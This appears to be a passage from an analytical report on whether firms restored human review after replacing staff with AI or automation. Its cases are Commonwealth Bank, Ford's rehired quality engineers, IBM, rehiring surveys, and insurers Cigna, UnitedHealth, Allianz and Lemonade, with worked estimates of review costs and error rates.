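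### AI and staffing since the reversal

McPherson says the bank also agreed to pause the voice bot's rollout. Even if it did, it kept expanding AI elsewhere in customer service. Tarre reports that by July 2026 the bank had a platform, built with Microsoft, that handled more than two million voice and message conversations a month. A central AI agent identifies what each customer wants and routes the conversation. Simple questions go to a bot, regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers whose language suggests they are vulnerable go to a person. That month, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported plans to extend the routing agent to other parts of the business.

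The bank says that about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. This figure has some of the same weaknesses as the figure of 2,000 calls. A customer who gives up, or who phones the next day, could count as resolved, and Tarre does not say how the bank counts these cases. He lists readiness criteria, deployment safeguards and automated escalation as protections. Escalation protects a vulnerable customer only if the software detects the vulnerability, and Tarre does not mention any review of a sample of interactions to measure how often it misses one.

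The remaining employees now do some review of AI output. When a customer reaches a specialist, an AI assistant summarizes the conversation so far and suggests responses, which the specialist can reject or change. The specialist does this while the customer waits, and checking the summary properly would mean reading the whole conversation, which the summary was meant to avoid. CPA's *Finance workers* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, describes a union study based on interviews across banking, insurance and pensions. Workers reported that AI had given customers false information and that correcting the errors made extra work. McPherson comments in the article that AI has "intensified" the work when it produces more than a person can safely check. The study does not measure how common these problems are or single out Commonwealth Bank.

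The bank has continued to cut jobs. It announced about 300 cuts in February 2026, most of them in technology. A later round removed about 120 jobs, and Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, ties six of them directly to automation. Another 176 technology and engineering roles followed in July. In September, the bank cut 172 more technology jobs and planned to redeploy another 232 people, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The union counts more than 1,000 cuts in the year. The four rounds total about 770, so the union's figure must include either other cuts or the redeployed staff. The bank says that more than 500 of the people affected moved into other roles there.

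Few of these cuts have a documented link to AI, and the bank has not published how many people now work in its call centres. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) nevertheless included these cuts among those a parliamentary committee was expected to raise with the heads of Australia's four largest banks in November.

The bank did change how it prepares employees for cuts after August 2025. It set up a A$90 million retraining scheme, the Future Workforce Program, and McPherson reports that it now consults some teams before it formally announces AI-related changes. Members of the collections team, for example, who arrange payment plans with customers behind on loans, can discuss future work, ask for retraining or volunteer for redundancy before the bank announces a decision. McPherson calls this a substantial change, though she says the union will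 need to watch how the bank applies it.

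## How often firms rehire after AI cuts, and Ford's return of quality engineers

Ford, the carmaker, brought people in to check work, whereas Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed how many people were available to answer customers. In June 2026 Ford executives said that automated quality systems had fallen short of their expectations and that the company had added about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees. Ford's own account doesn't support the claim that it had fired people for AI, though many reports presented the hiring as a company begging people it had fired for AI to return. Surveys that count such reversals don't record whether anyone has resumed checking work.

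### Who the engineers are and what they do

Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford hired the 350 engineers over three years, from its former staff and from suppliers. The hiring therefore began in about 2023, when Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one executive, Kumar Galhotra.

Not all of the quality engineers Ford added were rehires. In a press release, Ford (2026) says it hired "roughly 300". In a later statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company says it added more than 350 "through internal promotions or new talent", which doesn't mention returning employees. Despite its title, The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes the engineers as rehired, newly hired or promoted. None of these accounts gives the number who had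 worked for Ford before.

It is also unclear why the earlier experts left. Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, says Ford had laid the engineers off for AI, but Ford has not said this in its published statements. The Next Web reported that Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of hardware engineering, was vague on the point. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and some of its experts may simply have retired or taken a buyout. Even if all 350 were returning employees, they would equal less than 7% of those jobs.

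The quality engineers Ford brought back have no daily production targets. They act as "internal auditors" and run mandatory weekly reviews of designs that haven't yet reached a factory, looking for parts likely to fail. They also train junior engineers and correct the company's AI tools. Rosenholtz concludes that Ford brought them back temporarily to train their own replacements, but the company statement in the same article doesn't describe the jobs as temporary.

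Of the cases so far, Ford's is the clearest return of human checking, but it only partly fits the definition of human review of AI. The engineers examine designs, and Ford has not said how much of a design comes from software. They are reviewing AI output when they correct an AI tool that gives poor results, but they also question colleagues' drawings, as senior engineers did long before AI.

### What the executives admitted

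Ford's executives spoke on a press call the day before the research company JD Power published a ranking that put Ford first among mainstream brands. Poon said Ford had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. He also said the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Galhotra said Ford had been relying "more and more on automated quality systems", according to AutoGuide's *Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better*.

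Poon's explanation was that the tools had been given too little of what the experienced engineers knew. For example, a list of requirements may specify the temperature a hose must withstand but not mention that a similar hose wore through after rubbing against a bracket for four winters. If the people who remember that have left, nobody can add it to the list or ask about the bracket in a meeting.

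These admissions went against Ford's interest, so they are more credible than its praise for itself. But the two executives made them just before a success, when a corrected mistake makes a good story, and neither named a defect that an AI system had missed. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the case as one in which AI caused harm to property. The entry relies on press coverage of the same remarks, so it is not independent evidence that AI caused any of the recalls.

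### Which systems were AI

Reports use "AI" for several different tools at Ford. The one described in most detail is a camera system that checks hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. When it finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who can fix the part before it moves on. The system uses ordinary smartphones, and Rogelberg reports more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. Spotting a badly seated connector in a picture is a standard use of machine learning, so the system is AI in the present sense, though it is not a language model or an agent.

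Here the software checks the work of people and machines, and a person rechecks it only when the software flags a problem. Ford has kept these cameras and still praises them. The returning engineers work much earlier, on the design, so they did not replace the cameras and do not normally check them.

The tool Poon described took in design requirements, so it sounds more like today's generative AI, but he did not say what kind of system it was or what it produced. Galhotra's "automated quality systems" could include any test equipment that runs without a person. It is also unclear whether Ford's software tests use AI. The Next Web says Ford added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests and a quality team of 40 people, but Ford's own account of how quality improved refers only to "automated scenarios" and never mentions AI.

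Ford also now takes a finished engine completely apart every day, up from about once every three months, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*. Predictive monitoring software chooses the engines, and people inspect every component. This resembles escalation more than sampled review, because the engines aren't chosen at random. It should find more faults per engine than random selection would, but it doesn't measure how common faults are in the other engines.

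### Whether the engineers improved quality

Ford's cars did get better by one measure. JD Power (2026) counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days, using 78,514 responses this year along with repair records. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The industry average fell from 192 to 175, its largest improvement since 1997. Ford therefore went from about average to 23 problems better than average, but roughly 17 points of its 41-point improvement match the industry-wide drop.

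The remaining 24 points are hard to attribute to design reviews. Ford says about half of its lead, 12.2 points, came from doing better than the industry in infotainment, such as screens and phone connections. It credits the new testing for its progress in software. The survey also counts features that work as intended but annoy people, and cupholders contributed more than anything else to this year's industry-wide improvement. JD Power's factory awards count only defects and malfunctions, not design problems, and no Ford plant won a top award.

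In the same years, Ford also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, sent teams to suppliers' factories, and brought suppliers into the design process earlier, which it credits with a 30% fall in problems at the launch of new models. Because these changes happened together, the ranking doesn't show how much the veterans contributed. Ford could make their contribution clearer by publishing how many faults the weekly reviews find and how many later turn up in parts that had passed a review. Readers could then estimate the share of faults the reviews catch.

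Recalls seem to suggest the opposite. Ford issued 153 in 2025, covering nearly 13 million vehicles. This was more than double the previous record, according to Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026). By late June 2026, Ford had issued another 51, covering more than 11 million vehicles. At that pace, it would finish the year with about a third fewer recalls than in 2025 but many more recalled vehicles, partly because one recall covered 4.4 million trucks.

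More recalls need not mean worse cars, since a company that looks harder finds more faults. Accardi reports in *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* that Ford gave this explanation for its 2025 record. Accardi also reports that about 40 of the recalls involved earlier software fixes that were incomplete or that Ford could not verify. Those recalls look less like a result of vigilance, because Ford had made repairs without knowing whether they worked.

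Recalls also arrive late. Ford built many of the vehicles it recalled in 2025 and 2026 before the veterans could have influenced their design. Galhotra said he expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones but could not say when. The 90-day survey has the opposite weakness, because it ends before most parts wear out. Ford's F-150, Mustang and Super Duty won their segments in that survey in 2025, the year of Ford's recall record. Buick leads the mass-market brands in JD Power's separate study of three-year-old vehicles, *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026).

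Warranty costs are the measure closest to what Ford cares about, since it pays them. They were about $450 million lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before, according to Fintool, and Ford expects the decline to continue through 2026. In *Ford Earnings*, Whiston (2026) wrote in October 2026 that the company was controlling warranty costs well, but gave no figure. The chief executive, Jim Farley, has spoken of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" of benefit. Rosenholtz attributes that sum to the rehired engineers, but in the fuller quotation Rogelberg gives, Farley is talking about falling warranty and recall costs in general. A year earlier, in remarks reproduced by Equibles, Galhotra had told investors that such savings depend on clean launches, few defects, durable parts and time. He mentioned engineering reviews as one way of catching defects sooner.

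### Why checking designs pays

Ford can justify the engineers' wages without knowing exactly how much they contribute. Assuming each engineer costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million. Rogelberg puts the cost of recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The engineers would cover their cost by preventing about 1.5% of that.

Catching design faults saves a car company so much money because it builds the same design many times. One recall of nearly 700,000 crossovers led to an estimated charge of $570 million, a little over $800 per vehicle. A reviewer who had caught that fault in the drawing would have prevented a loss equal to eight years' pay for the entire group. A person who reads chatbot conversations prevents one bad answer at a time, unless she spots a pattern that the firm can correct everywhere.

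Ford also bears much of the loss itself, because it pays for warranty and recall repairs. Drivers still lose time and face the danger of a fault on the road, but Ford's share of the loss, *s* in the break-even rule, is high enough to make checking worthwhile financially. Ford pays for these repairs years after the design work, which may help explain how it could run short of experienced checkers before it noticed.

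### IBM's human-resources assistant

Reporters added a layoff to Ford's case that the company had not described, and the popular story about IBM adds a rehiring. In that story, IBM replaced about 8,000 employees with AI and then had to hire as many back. The number probably comes from a 2023 forecast by IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who told Bloomberg that AI might replace some 7,800 back-office jobs over five years. The reduction was to come largely from not filling vacancies.

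IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. IBM's assistant, AskHR, answers employees' routine questions and passes those it cannot handle to a person. Krishna also said that IBM's total employment had risen because the company had put more money into programmers and sales staff. Total employment could have risen without IBM rehiring anyone in human resources, and the added programmers and sales staff do not check AskHR's answers.

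### What the surveys count

Individual cases can't show how common reversals are, so articles about them often add a survey figure. The most quoted is from the research firm Forrester, which wrote in its predictions for 2026 that 55% of employers regret laying off workers because of AI. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, had published the same percentage in April 2025, and the two may be the same finding. In Orgvue's survey of more than 1,000 senior managers, 39% had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55%, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

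A firm can regret a cut without needing to hire anyone back. It may have dismissed the wrong people, moved too early or paid too much in severance, and it may still be saving money from the cut.

Gartner, another research firm, reported in April 2026 that 31% of the 321 customer-service leaders it surveyed had made or planned layoffs driven by AI. The survey doesn't directly measure how many reversed those cuts. Only about 100 respondents are in that 31%, and those who had only planned layoffs had nothing yet to reverse. If Gartner asked all 100 whether they had rehired, the margin of error would be around ten percentage points either way, even with a perfectly random sample.

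Gartner and Forrester have also published forecasts of rehiring. Readers often mistake these for measured results, but most of the predicted rehirings had not happened when the forecasts were made. Gartner predicted in early 2026 that by 2027 half of the companies that had cut customer-service staff because of AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Forrester predicted that firms would quietly refill half of the jobs they had cut citing AI, but abroad or at lower pay.

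Gartner's forecast also refers to half of companies, while Forrester's half refers to jobs. Suppose that 100 companies each cut 100 jobs, and that 50 of them later refill five jobs each. Half of the companies have rehired, but they have restored only 250 of the 10,000 jobs, or 2.5%.

Surveys of workers count workers rather than firms. In October 2026 SHL, which sells tests for selecting and assessing staff, surveyed 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain. Two respondents at the same large employer may describe the same event. If two firms with 10,000 employees each rehire and eight firms with 100 each do not, 20% of the firms have rehired, but 96% of the workers are at a firm that has. Workers also see mainly their own department and may not know whether a new colleague fills an old job. The hiring managers surveyed by Robert Half, a recruitment company, know more about which jobs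 are being refilled, but they too answer for the part of the firm they hire for.

All of these sponsors sell services to worried employers. Robert Half earns fees when companies hire, and the research firms sell advice on avoiding mistakes with AI. Their figures may still be accurate, but this interest affects which questions they ask and which answers they publicise. A recruiter, for example, has little reason to report how many firms cut jobs and were satisfied with the result.

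Firms underreport both successful AI cuts and rehiring. They rarely announce that an AI system is working well after a staff cut. They also may not announce that they have refilled a job in another country or under a new title, and a survey respondent could honestly leave that out.

Rehiring is a poor measure of whether a firm has resumed human review, since returning staff may only answer overflow calls. Ford did add people to check work, but it might not count as a reversal. A manager there could truthfully report no layoffs because of AI, which would exclude Ford from questions about regret or rehiring, and the engineers it promoted were never rehired. To measure review, researchers would have to ask firms what share of the AI system's finished work a person examined last month, and what that share was before the cut.

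## Insurance claims: denials signed in seconds and small payments made automatically

Ford pays for most of the faults its engineers miss, but a health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test leaves the patient with the bill. The insurer loses money only if the patient contests the refusal and wins. Patients have sued two large American insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, over software that allegedly took such decisions away from physicians. Both insurers still employ physicians who take formal responsibility for denials, and the dispute is over whether those physicians really decide. Some property insurers have instead automated approvals, and pay small claims within minutes or even seconds.

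### How an insurer judges medical necessity

After treating a patient, an American doctor usually sends the insurer a claim with one code for the diagnosis and another for the procedure. The insurer may refuse the claim for administrative reasons, such as lapsed coverage, or because it considers the procedure not medically necessary, meaning roughly that the patient's condition did not call for it.

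Medical necessity often depends on facts that the two codes leave out, such as earlier test results or what the doctor had already ruled out. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reported that many states require a physician to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Insurers employ physicians called medical directors to do these reviews. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise.

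An insurer can make this judgement before treatment begins (prior authorization), during a stay in a nursing facility, or after the patient has gone home. A refusal before or during treatment may prevent or end it, while a refusal afterwards leaves the patient with a bill.

In a proper review, a nurse typically screens the claim before a medical director reviews it. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing one denial can cost a few hundred dollars, and many tests cost no more than that. Cigna therefore used to pay many small claims without looking into them. Its former executive Alan Muney said a claim often "costs more to review than it does to just pay for it".

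### Cigna's PxDx

Muney, a former pediatrician, joined Cigna's search for savings in 2010. His team drew up a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. The company came to call the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

The software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each claim against a list. If the list pairs them, Cigna can pay without involving anyone. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and groups it with other mismatches. A medical director then signs the batch electronically, and each patient receives a letter with the director's signature saying that the test was not medically necessary. According to Muney, a PxDx denial "is not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

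In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica examined. Three medical directors accounted for about 264,000 of them. Reviewing 300,000 claims at that speed takes 100 hours of physician time, while spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 physicians. At $150 an hour, the longer reviews would cost $3.75 million instead of $15,000.

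Five minutes is a low estimate, since it leaves little time to find and read a patient's records. If a full review cost $200, the low end of what the former executives described, 300,000 reviews would cost $60 million. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna responded to the patients' lawsuit by saying it uses technology to verify coding. The company has also described PxDx as simple sorting, not AI.

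Cigna is probably right about the technology, because looking up a pair of codes in a list requires no machine learning. But a physician who signs fifty denials in ten seconds isn't reviewing them, whether the software behind them is a lookup table or a language model. The description of PxDx as a check on coding is harder to accept, because Cigna told patients in its letters that their tests were medically unnecessary. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public health programmes, also stop payment automatically when a claim has the wrong codes, but their system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

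### What PxDx replaced

For many small claims, PxDx seems to have replaced payment without any review, rather than careful review by physicians. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. A company presentation described the existing policy as "Pay for all conditions without review". Cigna added the test after estimating that doing so would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save $2.4 million a year in medical costs.

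Cigna saved about $135 per denied claim. If each denial had required a $200 review, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million, so it would have done better to keep paying the claims. The requirement for physician review had therefore protected these patients even though no physician read their claims, because it made denials too expensive. Batch signing removed that protection by making denials nearly free.

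Muney argues that the system cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that everybody gains when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. He may be right about many of the claims. Insurers do receive bills for useless tests, and paying every small claim invites more of them. But Cigna needed to know how often the list was wrong for individual patients, and it couldn't learn that by signing denials in batches.

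Nick van Terheyden's case shows how such a list can fail. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, even though the test was how his doctor had found it. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's mistake shows that reading the claim, instead of signing the denial in 1.2 seconds, would not have guaranteed a correct answer.

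A fixed list is easier to check than a language model because it treats all claims with the same codes alike. A firm could have physicians examine fifty denials for each pair of codes and correct the list where they found mistakes. With 500 common pairs and five minutes a case, that would take about 2,100 hours, a twelfth of the time needed to read all 300,000 denials. Sampling would find rules that are usually wrong, but it would miss patients whose unusual histories make an otherwise sensible rule wrong for them, and it would not satisfy a law that requires a physician to consider every claim.

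### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's software is used for patients who are still receiving care under Medicare Advantage plans. In these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more of it if members spend fewer days in nursing facilities.

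naviHealth, a company that manages such care, began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it the following year. Its program, nH Predict, compares a patient who has just left hospital with past patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. It also estimates how much the patient will recover, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and where similar patients went afterwards. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts the number of past patients in its database at about six million. He is a former Cigna employee and a critic of the industry.

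The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he was done, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of the physicians who should have made those decisions.

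UnitedHealth Group describes a different process in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow each patient's progress. They can approve further coverage but cannot deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that more care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's information individually. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

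If this account is accurate, nH Predict could still influence who loses coverage, even if the medical director judges each case honestly and never sees the prediction. Coordinators use it to help decide when to next review whether a patient should stay, though UnitedHealth says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. If two similar patients each need thirty days of care, and the coordinator reviews one on day 17 and the other on day 28, the first could be denied coverage eleven days earlier.

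Coordinators' incentives could have a larger effect. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and employees who missed it risked discipline. On a projected 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. It would still have given coordinators a reason to refer patients to a physician when they were about to exceed their predicted stay. A rule that only physicians may deny coverage does little to protect those patients if physicians usually agree with the referral.

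Data from UnitedHealth could settle much of this. If medical directors exercise independent judgement, they should approve a fair number of the cases coordinators refer to them and spend more than a few seconds on each. If the software determines when coverage ends, denials should cluster around the predicted discharge date, even for patients whose records show a slower recovery than expected.

### The contract claims and the discovery order

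In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the lawsuit's seven state-law claims. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith that accompanies a contract. The lawsuit will not directly decide whether Lokken needed more care. Patients normally have to complete Medicare's appeals process before suing, but Tunheim waived that requirement. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that he found the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would have been futile.

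The two remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The case therefore tests whether an insurer that promises human review in a contract has to provide it. As one measure of their loss, the plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid, because they paid for a plan in which clinicians would review claims and received a plan worth less. On this theory, a member could recover money for the missing review without proving that a particular denial was medically wrong.

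In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) settled a dispute about what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company has to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce documents on the savings it expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. The staff records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to employees who missed it. The court refused to make the company produce the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. It also excluded general financial data and documents about facilities where naviHealth does not use the program. The company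 had until 29 April to hand over the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

Without the source code, the plaintiffs may struggle to show why nH Predict predicted nineteen days for a particular patient instead of thirty. They need the code less for the contract claims, which depend on what UnitedHealth's employees did with the prediction.

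The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed. UnitedHealth also gained naviHealth's reviewers and procedures, and stricter reviewers could have raised the denial rate without any algorithm. A higher rate also doesn't show by itself that the additional denials were wrong.

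### The alleged 90% error rate

The 90% error rate that many reports of the case attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs. As Potter explains, it is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose UnitedHealth denies 100,000 requests. At those rates, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials. So at least 180 of the 100,000 denials (0.18%) were wrong, but the true error rate could be anywhere from there to nearly 100%.

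Patients with strong cases and supportive doctors have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. Some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, which would lower the reversal rate. If half of all denials were wrong, wrongly denied patients would have to be nine times as likely to appeal as the others for 90% of appeals to succeed. If a fifth were wrong, they would have to be 36 times as likely, and if a twentieth were wrong, 171 times. The high reversal rate therefore makes a very low error rate hard to believe, but it does not make it likely that 90% of all denials are wrong.

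A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the original denial was an error, because the doctor may have supplied records during the appeal that the insurer had never seen. The denial would then have been reasonable on the information available, though the patient should still have received the care. The 90% figure also doesn't measure the program's accuracy, because it concerns denials, which UnitedHealth says physicians make. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the program's predicted stays with how long patients turned out to need, which is difficult once a denial has cut the stay short.

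The lawsuit's 0.2% figure may come from general federal data rather than from naviHealth's patients. PBS News Hour, citing federal data, reported that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Potter gives a much higher appeal rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Its insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

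| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | 12% | more than 80% | about 10% |
| PxDx, Cigna's own estimate of appeals | 5% | not published | at most 5% |

A random sample of denials would give a much better estimate of the share that are wrong than any of these appeals. If independent physicians reread 1,000 of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. At half an hour per denial and $150 an hour, the review would cost $75,000. By comparison, UnitedHealth reported operating earnings of about $32 billion in 2023.

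### How rare appeals make errors cheap

The last column of the table also matters to an insurer's finances. In the earlier illustration of the break-even rule, reviewing a claim denial saved the insurer money only if the insurer bore more than about 16% of the loss from errors. If an insurer bears a loss only when a patient appeals and wins, all of the shares in the table are below that level.

The incentive is stronger than this, because an insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps money it owed. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a $350 test, 5% of patients appeal such denials, 80% of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle. On average, the insurer pays back $14 and spends $15 on appeals for each wrong denial, which leaves it $321 better off than if it had paid the claim. If a reviewer catches the mistake, the insurer loses that $321 and also pays for the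 reviewer's time.

With the same figures, the insurer gains from wrong denials until about 60% of the affected patients appeal. The appeal rate for small claims is far lower, since a patient may reasonably decide that $350 isn't worth months of letters. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, described the reasoning to ProPublica as "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" He had no part in developing PxDx and was explaining the economics, so his remark is not evidence that Cigna intended this.

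When an employer funds a plan and Cigna only administers it, the saving goes first to the employer. Cigna benefits less directly, because it can offer employers a cheaper plan.

Because few patients appeal, an insurer also can't tell from appeals alone whether its denials are correct. A manager who sees that 95% of denials go unchallenged may sincerely conclude that the list works well. But ProPublica reports that reviewers had overturned about 80% of certain contested prior-authorization denials. In a letter to Cigna, a member of Congress argued that if PxDx denials were overturned at a similar rate, policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

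### Where the lawsuits stand

A class action can change this calculation by combining losses that are too small to pursue one at a time. If 300,000 patients each lost $200, the total would be $60 million. Much therefore depends on whether the courts let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, a step called class certification.

In the UnitedHealth case, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and required the case to be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because at a hearing on 1 September Elkins extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate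 doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. If it succeeds, the defence could defeat the argument that members overpaid for their plans. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied liability and argued that the case is unsuitable for a class action.

The Cigna plaintiffs have had trouble showing that PxDx affected them. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, though he allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to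 claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can hardly know before suing whether PxDx was used, because a batch denial arrives as a letter with a doctor's signature, as a careful denial would.

By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, neither of them among the patients who first sued. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposes deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. Because the arguments over certification run into spring 2027 in both the UnitedHealth and the Cigna case, neither court has yet had to decide whether physicians were involved enough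 in these denials.

### Small payments at Allianz and Lemonade

Property insurers also receive claims that are small relative to the cost of reviewing them. In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia called Project Nemo, which handles claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled during a power cut. These claims arrive in large numbers after storms, when employees are also handling claims for damaged houses.

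Nemo uses seven AI agents. Some check whether the policy covers the loss, whether weather data are consistent with a power cut at that address, and whether there are signs of fraud. Another calculates the payment, and another writes a summary for audit. Allianz says that the agents finish in under five minutes and that a claims employee then reviews the result and makes the final decision on payment. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. Allianz also reports that processing and settlement take 80% less time than before, but that figure doesn't measure how much money the company saves or how long the employee spends on each claim.

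Lemonade, an American insurer that began with cover for renters and homeowners, goes further and lets software pay some claims on its own. In a case it has often advertised, a customer claimed $979 for a stolen coat, and the company's claims bot compared the claim with the policy, ran eighteen fraud checks and sent the payment instructions in three seconds. Other claims go to employees. In its 2020 prospectus, Lemonade said that the bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human involvement and at no handling cost. A year later, after public criticism of its use of AI, it said that it did not let AI reject claims. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company had changed its practice. Under the policy it described in 2021, software can approve a claim but only a person can refuse it, which is close to the reverse of PxDx.

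### Wrong payments and wrong denials

An insurer that pays a claim it didn't owe bears the entire loss, so the break-even rule applies to it directly. Suppose Allianz receives claims averaging A$300, 5% of them are invalid, and a reviewer catches 60% of those. Each review then prevents an average loss of A$9. A fifteen-minute review at A$60 an hour costs A$15, which is more than it saves. If software has already collected the policy terms and the weather data, and the reviewer needs only two minutes, the review costs A$2 and is worth doing. Automation can make human review affordable for claims that were previously too small to check, provided the shorter review still catches the errors. After several hundred valid claims in a row, approval fatigue could push the detection rate well below 60%.

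A limit of A$500 also caps the cost of each mistake, but not the number of mistakes. If people discover which photographs and descriptions pass the fraud checks, invalid claims may become much more common. Customers won't appeal when they are paid too much, so the insurer has to look for these claims itself, for example by investigating a random sample of paid claims. It has a clear financial reason to do so.

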